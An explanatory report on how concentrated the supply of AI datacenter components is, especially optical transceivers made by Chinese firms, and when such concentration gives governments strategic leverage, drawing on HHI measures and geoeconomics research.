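# Supply-chain concentration in AI datacenter hardware and its use as strategic leverage

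## What is inside an AI datacenter, and how is concentrated supply measured?

An AI datacenter is a building, or a campus of several, full of computers with specialised chips that train and run AI models. Many of the largest belong to hyperscalers, the few companies that run very large datacenters, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. None of them makes everything it installs. Chips, memory, lasers, pumps, transformers and batteries arrive through long supply chains, and at some steps a handful of firms, or the factories of one country, supply most of the world's buyers. Economists call this concentration. It gives a firm or government leverage when that firm or government can change another party's behaviour by cutting supply or threatening to. The two leading AI powers have each restricted supplies to the other. The United States limits sales of advanced AI chips to China, and China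 has limited exports of gallium, a metal used in some chips.

### From the grid to the chip

Engineers measure a datacenter's size by its electrical power rather than its floor area, and the largest sites need about a gigawatt. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *What you need to know about AI data centers* that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will need as much electricity as the city of Seattle.

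That power travels over transmission lines at a hundred thousand volts or more, but the chips work at around one volt, so much of the equipment on site is there to lower the voltage. The line ends at a substation, a fenced yard of electrical gear where large transformers (copper coils around an iron core) bring the voltage down. Smaller transformers beside the buildings lower it again. Switchgear, the breakers and switches that route and cut electric power, sends the current to each hall and isolates any section that develops a fault. If either the transformers or the switchgear is missing, no usable power reaches the computers. A company in a hurry may build gas turbines on site, as the developers at Abilene did, but the turbines' output still has to pass through transformers and switchgear. Nearly all sites with their own turbines eventually join the grid, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*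 for finding datacenters in satellite pictures.

Backup equipment supplies power when the main supply fails. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries with its electronics, takes over within a fraction of a second while diesel generators start up. The plans for one datacenter in Project Rainier, which Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic, include 238 generators. A site cannot run without a transformer but could run without backup, though one dip in the grid's voltage might then stop every machine in the hall.

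The halls of an AI datacenter contain racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. The processors in the rack use more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times what a rack in an ordinary datacenter uses. Each accelerator also has high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data to the processor. HBM sits beside the processor in the same package, so a chipmaker that runs short of it cannot ship the processor and add the memory later. HBM makes up 63 per cent of the component cost of AI chips, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

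A large model needs thousands of accelerators that exchange results continually, so the network matters nearly as much as the chips. TrendForce's *AI Data Center Capex Breakdown and Future Outlook* (2025) distinguishes the back-end network, which connects the accelerators to one another, from the front-end network, which carries the servers' other traffic. Switches direct the data in both. Copper cable works over short distances. Over longer ones, the data travels as light through glass fibre, and a plug-in module at each end, called an optical transceiver, converts between electrical signals and light. Racks without transceivers can still compute, but an operator cannot spread one large training run across them.

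Almost all the electricity ends up as heat, and air cannot carry it away fast enough from racks this dense. A liquid coolant therefore flows through cold plates, which are metal blocks with fine channels that sit on the chips. A coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet of pumps and controls, circulates the coolant and transfers its heat to a separate water loop. The water carries the heat out of the hall to chillers, which work like large refrigerators. The chillers release the heat outdoors, in some designs through towers where more water evaporates. If the cooling fails, the chips overheat, slow down and eventually shut down.

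### What the parts cost

Two public estimates of the price of a site are fairly close. The broker Bernstein, whose figures Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), put a gigawatt at about $35 billion. Epoch AI arrived in May 2026 at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to run the place. Nvidia itself has spoken of $50 billion to $60 billion, probably, in Bernstein's view, because Nvidia had later and dearer generations of chips in mind. Bernstein's breakdown is the more detailed of the two:

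| Part | Share of up-front cost |
|---|---|
| Accelerators (GPUs) | 39% |
| Networking (switches, cables, network cards, connectors) | 13% |
| Generators and turbines | 6% |
| Transformers | 5% |
| Uninterruptible power supplies | 4% |
| Cooling | 4% |
| Ordinary processors (CPUs) | 3% |
| Storage | 1–1.5% |

These lines add up to about three-quarters of the total, and none of them separately covers switchgear or the building. McKinsey (2025) partly fills this gap by breaking down the spending outside the computers. Power equipment takes 35 to 40 per cent, cooling 12 to 18 per cent and fibre networking 2 to 3 per cent, while construction, labour and design take most of the rest. The shares of the total will change. Bernstein and Epoch AI both took the GB200 rack as their standard machine, and TrendForce expects computing's share to grow as builders install more powerful servers.

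A datacenter can depend on a part that makes up only a small share of its cost, so losing the part altogether is different from paying more for it. Transformers, at 5 per cent of Bernstein's total, come to about $1.75 billion. In Epoch AI's cost model, a gigawatt site costs $8.5 billion a year once the purchase price is spread over the life of the equipment, and all but $0.9 billion of that is the cost of capital goods. An owner whose site lacked only its transformers would therefore bear roughly $630 million a month in capital costs for idle equipment, and a three-month wait would cost more than the transformers. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, Epoch AI's yearly total would rise to about $13 billion, and the cost of waiting would rise with it. This is a worst case, since an owner who foresaw the delay would postpone the chips as well. The Information has reported delays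 of this kind for gas turbines, water-cooling systems and grid connections.

### Measuring concentration

The usual yardstick for concentrated supply is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the suppliers' market shares in per cent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

In a hypothetical market where three firms hold 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the index is 50² + 30² + 20² = 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. A market with a single supplier would score 100², or 10,000, and one with very many small suppliers would score close to 0. Squaring gives larger firms more weight, so the firm with half the market contributes about two-thirds of the 3,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here about 2.6.

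American competition authorities use the index to judge mergers. The Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, part of the 2023 Merger Guidelines, calls a market above 1,800 "highly concentrated". Five equal firms score 2,000 and six score 1,667. The agencies first set the threshold at 1,800 in 1982, raised it to 2,500 in 2010 and returned it to 1,800 in 2023. The Federal Trade Commission has since confirmed that the 2023 guidelines remain in effect. Merger law is concerned with harm to competition, and the threshold is a poor test of national security because a market of twenty equal firms scores only 500 even if all of them are in the same country.

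For that reason analysts also count by country, and the result depends on whether they use the country where a firm has its headquarters or the one where it assembles its products. Suppose that in the invented market the firms with 50 and 20 per cent have their headquarters in country A, the third firm has its headquarters in country B, and all three assemble their products in country C. The index is 5,800 when counted by headquarters, with shares of 70 and 30 per cent, and 10,000 when counted by place of assembly. The location of headquarters affects whose laws bind a company's managers, while the place of assembly affects whose customs officers can hold the goods at the port and where a strike or an earthquake would stop production.

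The market shares used in the formula also depend on what is measured. A firm that sells many cheap, slow modules may lead a market in units but trail in revenue. The legal text *Measuring Market Power* explains that the two measures agree only where all suppliers charge the same price. Unit counts can also misrepresent performance. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 per cent more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the previous quarter, but the computing power of those shipments doubled because the newer chips are more powerful. A third measure is manufacturing capacity, meaning what factories could make rather than what they sold. It is the most useful measure for a buyer who has lost a supplier and must find spare capacity elsewhere, but it is also the hardest to observe from outside.

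Trade statistics are not conclusive, even for finished servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, although both figures should describe the same goods. Epoch AI finds the gap consistent with large-scale chip smuggling.

### Concentration along the supply chain

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured concentration across much of the AI supply chain using the HHI, with figures as of July 2026. The main finding is that concentration rises from AI models and cloud computing, which are downstream, nearest the final user, towards refined minerals, which are upstream, nearest the raw material. Use of AI models scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, both under the American threshold. HBM scores 4,174. Advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor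 into a working accelerator, scores 8,100. The machines that print the finest chip circuits score 10,000 because the Dutch company ASML is their only maker. Among minerals, refining scores range from 2,584 for copper to 8,649 for graphite, and gallium production scores 9,804.

Part of that slope comes from a change in the unit of counting. Akimitsu scores models, cloud, memory and packaging by firm, but minerals by country. Adding together the shares of suppliers from the same country before squaring always raises the index, so this method tends to raise the mineral scores. Akimitsu's figures for frontier AI models show the same effect, with a score of around 500 when counted by developer and about 5,500 when counted by the developers' home countries. The second score is higher than HBM's score by firm. Steps with one dominant firm score about the same either way, because that firm has only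 one home country. Packaging and chip-printing machines therefore remain well above models on both counts, as do graphite, rare earths and gallium, but not copper.

Akimitsu acknowledges that the figures vary in quality and labels each one as measured, derived, modelled or a proxy. The best are the US Geological Survey's official statistics on mineral production. The model-usage score relies on a single platform that routes requests to different models, and the cloud score uses revenue as a proxy for installed computing power. Several of the chip figures come from commercial market trackers, and most refining shares come from industry bodies. Where a source names only the leading supplier, Akimitsu squares that supplier's share and leaves out the rest. The result is a lower bound if the share is correct, but it depends on a single estimate. For example, the packaging index of 8,100 is the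 square of the 90 per cent share attributed to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. If the true share were 80 per cent, the same method would give 6,400, which is still very high but no longer level with rare-earth processing.

No such index exists for much of the equipment in an AI datacenter. Akimitsu gives none for optical transceivers, cooling equipment, transformers or robots. For electricity, Akimitsu reports a wait of about five years to connect a new power plant to the American grid, rather than a market share. Public documents cannot easily fill the gap. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) extracted relationships among some 9,700 organisations from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and company posts. They caution that such sources omit private deals and give the densest coverage to the large model developers, which are far removed in the supply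 chain from the firms that make pumps and circuit breakers.

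## When does a large share of supply give leverage?

In 1945 the economist Albert Hirschman devised a version of the concentration index for countries rather than firms, to measure how far a country's trade depended on a few large partners. His book, *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade*, examined how Nazi Germany had arranged its trade between the wars to gain power over its neighbours. Hirschman rejected the view that trade is politically harmless because both sides enter it freely and both gain. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) summarises his answer as being that both sides can gain unequally, and that this inequality is a source of power.

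If a small country sells 40 per cent of its exports to a large neighbour, and these make up 2 per cent of the neighbour's imports, ending the trade would hurt both countries but cause a crisis only in the small one. Both governments would know this when negotiating about anything else. Hirschman called this the influence effect. According to an essay on interest.co.nz, he also described a supply effect, in which a government uses trade to stockpile goods and shift its purchases towards reliable partners, making itself less vulnerable to pressure.

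### Hubs and chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) shifted the analysis from pairs of countries to networks. They observe that firms seeking efficiency tend to build networks around a few hubs, because each newcomer prefers to connect where most others already are. A government with authority over a hub can use it against outsiders, which they call weaponized interdependence. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network to gain a bargaining advantage over others.

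Their main example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative through which banks send each other payment instructions. It opened in 1973, partly because European banks and some American ones feared depending on a system that a single New York bank was building. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions and carried more than 6.5 billion messages a year. SWIFT let the banks avoid depending on one firm, but it also became a hub that governments could use as leverage.

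Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a government can use a hub. Under the panopticon effect, it gathers information from whatever passes through the hub. Under the chokepoint effect, it cuts others off from the hub or penalises them for using it. Both require legal or physical authority over the hub and domestic institutions able to use that authority. The European Union hosted SWIFT but had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office, and it could direct SWIFT only when all its member states agreed. The US government collected a great deal of intelligence from internet firms on its own soil, but no US agency had the power to make those firms cut other countries off.

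Datacenter parts fit this theory imperfectly. A bank gains from SWIFT because other banks use it, but a transformer works equally well no matter who else has bought one. Farrell and Newman exclude goods with many suppliers, and they give oil as an example of a market with no single point of control. The point about institutions still applies, and so does the idea of a chokepoint, a step that buyers cannot bypass within the time that matters to them. The panopticon effect applies more weakly, though a dominant supplier learns from its orders who is building what, and a government that licenses exports can ask who the final customer is.

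### How far a threat can go

Economists have since put Hirschman's idea into equations. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, model a powerful country, or hegemon, that has no legal authority over foreign firms and governments. It can only make refusal expensive. A target complies if

cost of the demand ≤ value of its business with the supply − value of its business without it

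The right-hand side is the most the hegemon can extract. It shrinks when the target finds a good alternative, since that raises the last term. It grows when the hegemon ties several threats together, so that a target that refuses one demand loses access to everything at once. The paper's example is a joint cut-off from dollar finance and semiconductors. A country with a moderate share of the supply of each of ten datacenter parts may therefore have more leverage than any one of those shares suggests.

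In a second paper, *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026), the same economists estimate what a target would lose. If the hegemon withholds its share ω of the foreign supply of some input, the effective price of buying that input abroad rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

Here σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily buyers can swap one country's product for another's. Clayton and colleagues set it at 6 for goods, where swapping is fairly easy, and at 1.78 for financial services, where it is hard. The formula then gives these multiples:

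| Share the hegemon withholds | Price multiple, easy to swap (σ = 6) | Price multiple, hard to swap (σ = 1.78) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 | 2.4 |
| 85% | 1.46 | 11 |
| 95% | 1.82 | 47 |

Leverage thus rises faster than the share of supply. Clayton and colleagues argue that a target facing 95 per cent control must accept almost any terms, while one facing 85 per cent has real options. The table strongly supports this for goods with poor substitutes. The step from 85 to 95 per cent matters much less for goods that buyers can easily replace.

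The formula describes the medium run, after buyers have rearranged their purchases, and it assumes that the target is too small to move world prices. The second assumption matters for datacenters. Suppose one country makes 85 per cent of the world's output of a part and refuses to sell to a buyer who takes 10 per cent of that output. The other producers make 15 per cent, so they could in principle supply this buyer while their former customers switch to the embargoing country. But a buyer who takes half of world output would still lack 70 per cent of what it needs, even if it bought everything the other producers make. An 85 per cent share that a medium-sized economy could withstand might therefore be a serious threat to American datacenter builders, if they buy a large part of world output.

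Using 2019 data, Clayton and colleagues also estimate that finance is an important source of American power and that almost all of China's power comes from manufactured goods. Their categories are broad, and they acknowledge that averages may hide high Chinese shares in particular inputs such as rare earths.

### Dearer parts and missing parts

A supplier can hurt its customers by charging more or by delivering less, and for most datacenter parts the second is far more serious. Akimitsu explains why with a standard result about costs. Let θ be an input's share of the cost of the finished product, that is, the input's price times the quantity used, divided by total cost. Then

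percentage rise in the product's cost = θ × percentage rise in the input's price

The rule is exact for small changes. For large changes, it holds if the maker keeps using the same quantity of the input, but overstates the rise if the maker can use less.

If a machine costs 100 and one of its parts costs 5, θ is 5 per cent, which is about the share of a datacenter's cost that the broker Bernstein assigns to transformers. If the part's price triples to 15, the machine costs 110, and the buyer will probably pay the extra 10 per cent.

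Now suppose the price stays at 5 but a third of the parts do not arrive. A buyer who planned 300 machines can finish only 200. The other 100 lack parts worth 500 in total, which leaves 9,500 worth of other equipment idle. The loss may be smaller if the buyer has spares, or if the part belongs to a backup system that the site can temporarily run without.

In an ordinary shortage, an operator with 95 at stake in each machine would outbid nearly anyone for a part that normally costs 5, and the buyers who could pay least would go without. Export controls prevent this because the government refuses sales based on who the customer is, so a high bid helps only if someone else is willing to resell the part.

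Evidence from natural disasters supports this too. Akimitsu cites Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), who found that shocks to suppliers impose large losses on their customers, especially when the input is specific and hard to replace. These studies measure the damage from a cut-off but not the concessions it might win, because natural disasters involve no demands.

### Five tests of leverage

Whether a share of supply gives leverage depends on how large the share is, how long buyers would need to replace the supplier, how much stock they hold, how much the supplier depends on those buyers, and how well it can stop re-exports from getting around a cut-off.

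The share has to be that of whoever would impose the cut-off, so a government's leverage calls for a count by country and a firm's for a count by firm. Time and stocks then determine how much a buyer goes without. Suppose that builders need 100 units of a part each month, and that a cut-off takes L of them away after the builders have bought what they can elsewhere. Other producers then add g units to their monthly output every month. The gap closes after L / g months, and by then the builders have missed

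L² / 2g units

With g at 5, the stock they would need to get through without idling a machine is as follows:

| Case | Months until the gap closes | Stock needed, in months of normal use |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off removes 60 units a month | 12 | 3.6 |
| Cut-off removes 30 units a month | 6 | 0.9 |
| Cut-off removes 60, but a quarter leaks back through third countries | 9 | 2.0 |
| Cut-off removes 60, and other producers need six months before they can expand | 18 | 7.2 |

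The figures are invented, but the pattern holds for any numbers. Halving the loss cuts the necessary stock to a quarter, because the gap is half as large and lasts half as long. A delay before anyone can expand production greatly increases the stock needed, and that delay is much longer when rival makers must first build a factory than when they have idle lines. Stocks mostly delay the effect of a cut-off. A builder with two months of parts can refuse a demand for two months, which may be long enough if the cut-off also hurts the country that imposed it.

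The fourth test is how much a restriction hurts the country that imposes it. The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye long argued that interdependence makes countries vulnerable to each other, so coercion tends to hurt the country using it too. Farrell and Newman reply that networks often grow more lopsided over time, leaving one side much more exposed. Both views can be right, but about different goods. The United States and China depend on each other, as their restrictions on chips and minerals show.

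A small cost share also makes a cut-off cheap for the seller. In the example above, the seller loses 500 in revenue while 9,500 of the buyer's equipment stands idle. Counting only lost sales would overstate a government's willingness to cut off a minor part, because what the other side could withhold in return is a stronger restraint.

The last test is whether the government can enforce the cut-off. Buyers can get around it if a trader in a third country can buy the part and resell it. Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments don't match, which suggests that traders do this with AI chips on a large scale. A large transformer, which travels on a special trailer, is harder to smuggle than an optical transceiver, which fits in a coat pocket. The government also needs customs officers who can trace goods and laws that reach foreign resellers. If factories in other countries make the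 same part, it needs those countries' governments to cooperate as well.

### Firms and states

Economists usually define market power as a firm's ability to charge more than a competitive price. Clayton and colleagues, in *Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics*, define power more broadly, as the ability to make a firm or government do something it would otherwise not want to do. The demand may concern prices, technology, trade with a third country or foreign policy.

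A firm with a dominant share seldom gains by refusing to sell, since every refusal costs it revenue. It normally raises prices or serves its best customers first. The main exception is a supplier that also competes with its customers, which may withhold the input from them, a practice economists call foreclosure. A government can order its firms to give up sales for purposes that earn those firms nothing, and it can threaten to cut off supply from many firms that would never coordinate on their own. It must also enforce the order. If a company has its headquarters in one country and its factories in another, either government may be able to stop a shipment, so neither can be sure that it will go through.

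Leverage also depends on whether the target is a firm or a government. The United States has induced European banks to stop financing trade between Iran and third countries, although the business was legal where the banks operated. Clayton and colleagues explain that pressing firms directly is attractive because a firm weighs only its private cost, which may be far below what the concession is worth to the government demanding it. A threatened hyperscaler might likewise accept conditions that Washington would refuse. Pressing a government gives up some of this advantage, but that government may influence domestic firms that the hegemon could not reach.

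### Does leverage wear out?

The main objection to treating a large share of supply as lasting leverage is that customers who have been cut off, or expect to be, look for other suppliers. After Western governments imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the much harsher financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. When the United States moved to exclude the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from its supply chains in 2018, the Chinese government began a major review of its reliance on foreign chips, according to Farrell and Newman.

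Clayton and colleagues used language models to read earnings calls and analyst reports for signs of how firms react to pressure. Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by spending more on research at home, while Western firms mostly reported complying and selling less to China. Higher research spending shows that customers want to stop relying on their suppliers, but not how soon they can.

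One reply to the objection is that alternatives take time to develop. Farrell and Newman argue that established networks resist change in the short and medium term, and that members stay until the disadvantages outweigh the benefits. Akimitsu's reasons why rivals are slow to appear in minerals also apply to much manufacturing. A new plant can't get financing without assured materials and buyers. The dominant supplier, whose costs are already lower from long experience, can also sell below cost until the newcomer fails. A government that wants a concession this year may accept losing its leverage in ten years. It can also slow that loss by subsidizing its exports, which keeps them cheap and makes alternatives look like bad investments.

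Clayton and colleagues reply differently and concede part of the objection. In their model, a hegemon gains by making a binding promise to limit its use of power, because customers who trust the promise do not build alternatives. Their paper interprets the World Trade Organization and the International Monetary Fund partly as such promises. The argument is theoretical, and the simplest version of the model is deliberately extreme, with every country cutting itself off completely unless the hegemon restrains itself. The argument still implies that a supplier can hold great leverage for decades and lose much of it soon after first using it seriously.

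The historical record is also a biased sample. When a threat works, the target gives way and no cut-off follows, so the recorded cut-offs overrepresent targets that were stubborn or well prepared. Nobody knows how large this bias is.

The steepness of the curve helps buyers. If most of a hegemon's power depends on its last few points of market share, a modest second source removes much of that power, at least for a buyer small enough to meet its needs from that source. In payment systems, departures can also lead to more departures, because each bank that leaves makes the system less useful to the rest. This doesn't happen with cold plates and transformers, which are just as useful to other buyers after one leaves. Leverage over these parts therefore declines only as fast as new factories open, which often depends on whether someone will guarantee their sales.

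## Who makes the optical transceivers, and who could replace them?

Chinese firms earn about 60 per cent of the world's revenue from datacenter transceivers, and the largest of them sells mostly to American hyperscalers. These Chinese firms depend on processors from two American companies and on lasers from American and Japanese ones. Each side would struggle to replace what the other supplies, and their relative leverage depends on what is inside a module and where the factories are.

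### Inside the module

One end of a transceiver plugs into a switch or a server's network card, and the other connects to the fibre. The electrical signal loses quality as it crosses the circuit board, so a digital signal processor (DSP) cleans it up. A laser supplies light, and a modulator varies it to carry the data. In the other direction, a photodetector turns arriving light into a faint current, an amplifier strengthens it and the DSP processes it. A small controller sets the laser and reports to the switch. Lenses and filters guide the light, while isolators keep reflections out of the laser. Quinn, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, writes that the DSP uses about half the module's power. Innolight, the leading Chinese maker, says lenses, isolators and similar passive parts make up 10 to 20 per cent of the cost of materials.

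Fast modules split their traffic among parallel lanes, commonly eight. In one design, each lane has its own electro-absorption modulated laser (EML), a chip that combines a laser and a modulator. Silicon releases energy mostly as heat rather than light, so makers build EMLs from indium phosphide. In the other design, silicon photonics, the modulators and photodetectors sit on a silicon chip, and a few continuously shining indium phosphide lasers supply light to all the lanes. According to CMB International's *光模块*, a broker's note on the industry, silicon photonics had a 33 per cent share in 2024 and should pass 50 per cent in 2026. Nearly all 1.6T modules already use it, according to the market research firm Cignal AI's *Datacom Optical Component Revenue Doubles to $7.7 Billion in 1Q26* (2026).

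Operators prefer copper where it works because an optical module draws roughly a hundred times the power of a one-metre copper cable, by Quinn's account. But at 200 gigabits a second per lane, copper becomes impractical beyond a metre or two, according to Tom's Hardware's *How optical interconnects and silicon photonics emerged as AI's next hot commodity*. Most links within a rack therefore use copper, and links between racks use fibre.

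Every optical link needs a module at each end, and a large cluster has several links per accelerator because its switches are arranged in layers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026) puts the number of modules in one cluster of Nvidia's GB200 machines at nearly 18,500. A simple model gives a similar number. If each accelerator has one link to a first layer of switches, and that layer has as much capacity to a second layer as it has to the accelerators, each accelerator accounts for two links and four modules. A cluster of 64 racks, with 4,608 accelerators, would need 18,432 modules. Real designs vary, since one module can carry two links and the biggest clusters add a third layer.

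A gigawatt site would need about 1.9 million transceivers, assuming four per accelerator and 150 kilowatts per rack, including its share of the cooling. By this estimate, the foundation's claim that a typical AI datacenter has millions of transceivers is true only of the very largest.

Demand on this scale is recent. TrendForce's *AI Interconnect Boom Drives Southeast Asia Outsourcing Expansion* (2026) projects that world shipments will rise from 26.5 million modules in 2023 to over 92 million in 2026. Cignal AI counted almost 20 million modules of 400G or faster in the first quarter of 2026, 145 per cent more than a year earlier.

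### Reconciling the market shares

Zhongji Innolight, the largest transceiver maker, grew out of a company that Liu Sheng founded in Suzhou in 2008 after working for several American optics firms. Google's parent, Alphabet, invested through its CapitalG fund in 2016 but no longer has a stake, according to The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* (2026). In 2017, a Shandong manufacturer of washing-machine motors took over Innolight, giving it a stock-market listing.

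Estimates of Innolight's share of datacenter transceiver revenue differ by several points, mainly because they cover different periods. Counterpoint Research's *Innolight, Coherent, Lumentum* (2026) gives about 27 per cent for 2025, and Yicai Global's *China’s Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong’s Largest Listing* gives a similar 28 per cent of high-speed datacenter transceivers for the same year. Cignal AI gives 25 per cent for early 2025 and 34 per cent, or $2.6 billion out of $7.7 billion, for the first quarter of 2026. The market doubled over that year, so Innolight's sales must have grown to about 2.7 times their earlier level. The firm's prospectus reports that its total revenue grew by 192 per cent, to 2.9 times its earlier level.

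Counterpoint ranks Coherent, an American company, second at 17 per cent, ahead of China's Eoptolink. Cignal AI ranks Eoptolink second, with $1.1 billion in early 2026.

Both estimates put Chinese firms at about 60 per cent of revenue, and Counterpoint adds that these firms ship nearly two-thirds of all units. These figures imply that the average module from a Chinese firm sells for about three-quarters as much as the average module from other firms. Product mix explains part of the difference. TrendForce notes that American makers concentrate on more expensive types, such as the coherent modules that carry data over long distances.

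TrendForce also estimates that Chinese makers will have about 56 per cent of the world's contract manufacturing capacity in 2026. Three of them that export to North America, Innolight, Eoptolink and Cambridge Industries Group, have about 46 per cent. If Chinese makers shipped two-thirds of units with 56 per cent of capacity, plants elsewhere would be running much emptier than theirs, which is hard to believe in a market with shortages. The shares probably differ because the capacity figure is a forecast for 2026, while the shipment figure includes many older, slower modules.

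On the HHI, the market looks moderately concentrated by firm and highly concentrated by country. Cignal AI puts the shares of Innolight, Eoptolink and a third Chinese firm, HG Genuine, at about 34, 14 and 3 per cent, which together contribute about 1,350 to the index. Adding Coherent, whose share Counterpoint puts at 17 per cent, would bring the index to around 1,640, still under the American threshold of 1,800 for high concentration. If China counts as one supplier, its 60 per cent share contributes 3,600, and the total would be 5,200 if one other country had the rest.

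The averages hide how much the fastest modules differ from the others. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan ranked suppliers by speed for the *Industry Overview* in a smaller Chinese maker's draft prospectus for a Hong Kong listing. The ranking replaces the companies' names with letters, but the descriptions and revenues fit Innolight, Eoptolink and Coherent. These are the 2025 revenue shares, with the HHI worked out from the full list:

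| Modules sold | Innolight | Eoptolink | Coherent | HHI by firm | HHI by country, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All speeds, including telecoms | 23.1% | 15.3% | 12.7% | 1,020 | 3,530 |
| 400G and faster | 29.2% | 18.0% | 8.2% | 1,310 | 3,990 |
| 800G and faster | 39.0% | 20.9% | 7.9% | 2,070 | 5,440 |

The last column is a minimum because it leaves out the small firms that Frost & Sullivan groups together. At 800G and above, the speeds that new AI clusters use, Chinese firms had at least 73 per cent of sales, and Innolight alone sold almost five times as much as Coherent.

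### What Chinese makers buy abroad

Innolight and Eoptolink assemble modules but buy most of the chips inside them. Counterpoint reports that they buy DSPs from the American companies Broadcom and Marvell, and lasers and other optical chips from Lumentum and Coherent in the United States and Mitsubishi Electric in Japan. MaxLinear, a smaller American supplier, also sells DSPs but has delayed production of those for 1.6T modules, according to Cignal AI's *2Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* (2026).

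Industry sources differ on where the lasers come from, though they may both be right. Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom* quotes an anonymous networking vendor as saying that "most lasers come through China", while Cignal AI maintains that most high-end lasers are made elsewhere. A laser that Lumentum makes outside China still comes through China if Innolight mounts it in a module in Suzhou. The vendor also did not distinguish the fastest lasers from the cheap ones in older equipment.

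For high-end lasers, the evidence favours Cignal AI's view. Counterpoint's list of suppliers includes only American and Japanese firms. Quinn, who traced the supply chain from module to raw material, found that Chinese firms lead in modules but rely on Western firms for the intermediate parts. Prices also support this view. According to Frost & Sullivan, the price of a standard 100-gigabit EML chip fell from 68.6 yuan in 2021 to 48.2 yuan in 2023, then rose to 58.0 yuan by 2025 because buyers could not get enough. If Chinese laser makers had been able to supply such chips in quantity, the shortage would probably have eased sooner.

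Western firms control the lasers, however, but not the materials and other parts that transceivers need. Laser makers depend on indium phosphide, and China has controlled its export since 2025. According to Cignal AI, packaging, substrates and passive parts such as isolators also come largely from China. Even a module assembled by an American firm would therefore contain Chinese parts or materials.

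China may find the lasers easier to replace than the DSPs. Silicon photonics needs fewer lasers, and the continuous-wave lasers it uses do not have to switch at high speed. A pilot line in Wuxi began mass-producing six-inch photonic wafers in 2025, and Chinese officials point out that photonic chips do not need the most advanced lithography machines, which China cannot buy. DSPs, however, need advanced manufacturing. In autumn 2026 Marvell presented DSPs made on a 2-nanometre process, according to Cignal AI's *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways*. Chinese chipmakers remain well behind that level.

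One company may soon sell both the processors and the lasers. On 2 November 2026, Marvell agreed to buy Lumentum in an all-stock deal that values Lumentum at $115 billion, according to *Marvell Technology, Inc. and Lumentum to Combine* (2026). The firms expect to close in the first half of 2028 if regulators and shareholders approve. Lumentum also sells finished modules, so the merged firm would supply Innolight with both parts while competing with it. That would give it a motive to withhold parts from Innolight, although losing Innolight's large orders would be expensive.

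### Assembly outside China

Chinese makers have moved part of their production out of China, mainly because they expected tariffs and other trade barriers. Counterpoint describes high-volume automated lines in Thailand, where Innolight and Eoptolink often do the final assembly, alignment, testing and shipping of modules for American customers. Cignal AI also mentions production in Indonesia, and The Wire China reports that Innolight plans to spend $700 million on a plant in Vietnam.

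Innolight sells to much of the world through TeraHop, a subsidiary with its own brand that also does research for overseas markets. TeraHop raised $517 million in November 2025 from Innolight's Singapore holding company and outside investors, and FilingReader (2025) reports that Innolight kept 67.7 per cent of TeraHop. Cignal AI asks whether a TeraHop module counts as Chinese if it is assembled in Malaysia with a Marvell DSP and Lumentum optics. Chinese customs officers cannot hold such a module at a port, but Beijing can give orders to Innolight, and the Malaysian plant still needs parts from China.

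The shares above are based on where each company is headquartered, so counting by factory location would lower China's share and raise Southeast Asia's. The Thai plants would help American buyers if a blockade or port closure cut off only mainland China, but not if Beijing told Innolight to stop selling.

### Why replacement takes years

American and other non-Chinese makers have the designs but too few factories. Lumentum left the module business and re-entered it only recently, by buying Cloud Light. Coherent has substantial capacity, some of it in China. Applied Optoelectronics, which makes its own lasers and is expanding in Texas, earned $81 million from datacenter optics in the first quarter of 2026, about 3 per cent of Innolight's total. It plans to be able to make over 650,000 modules of 800G and 1.6T a month by the end of 2026, according to Converge Digest's *AOI Posts Record Q1 Revenue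 as 400G, 800G AI Optics Demand Accelerates*. That would be about a tenth of the high-speed modules the industry shipped in early 2026, and Cignal AI called the company's growth target "unbelievable".

Coherent and Lumentum have begun outsourcing assembly to contract manufacturers in Southeast Asia, a shift TrendForce expects to benefit Taiwanese firms with factories there. The best-placed contractor is Fabrinet, which Nvidia already uses heavily. But Fabrinet told investors that widespread shortages were holding its shipments below demand, and Cignal AI thinks it would need years to replace Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine. Those three earn 51 per cent of revenue, so without them everyone else would have to roughly double output to keep supply at its early-2026 level. Buyers want far more than that, and Cignal AI expects shipments of 800G modules to more than double during 2026.

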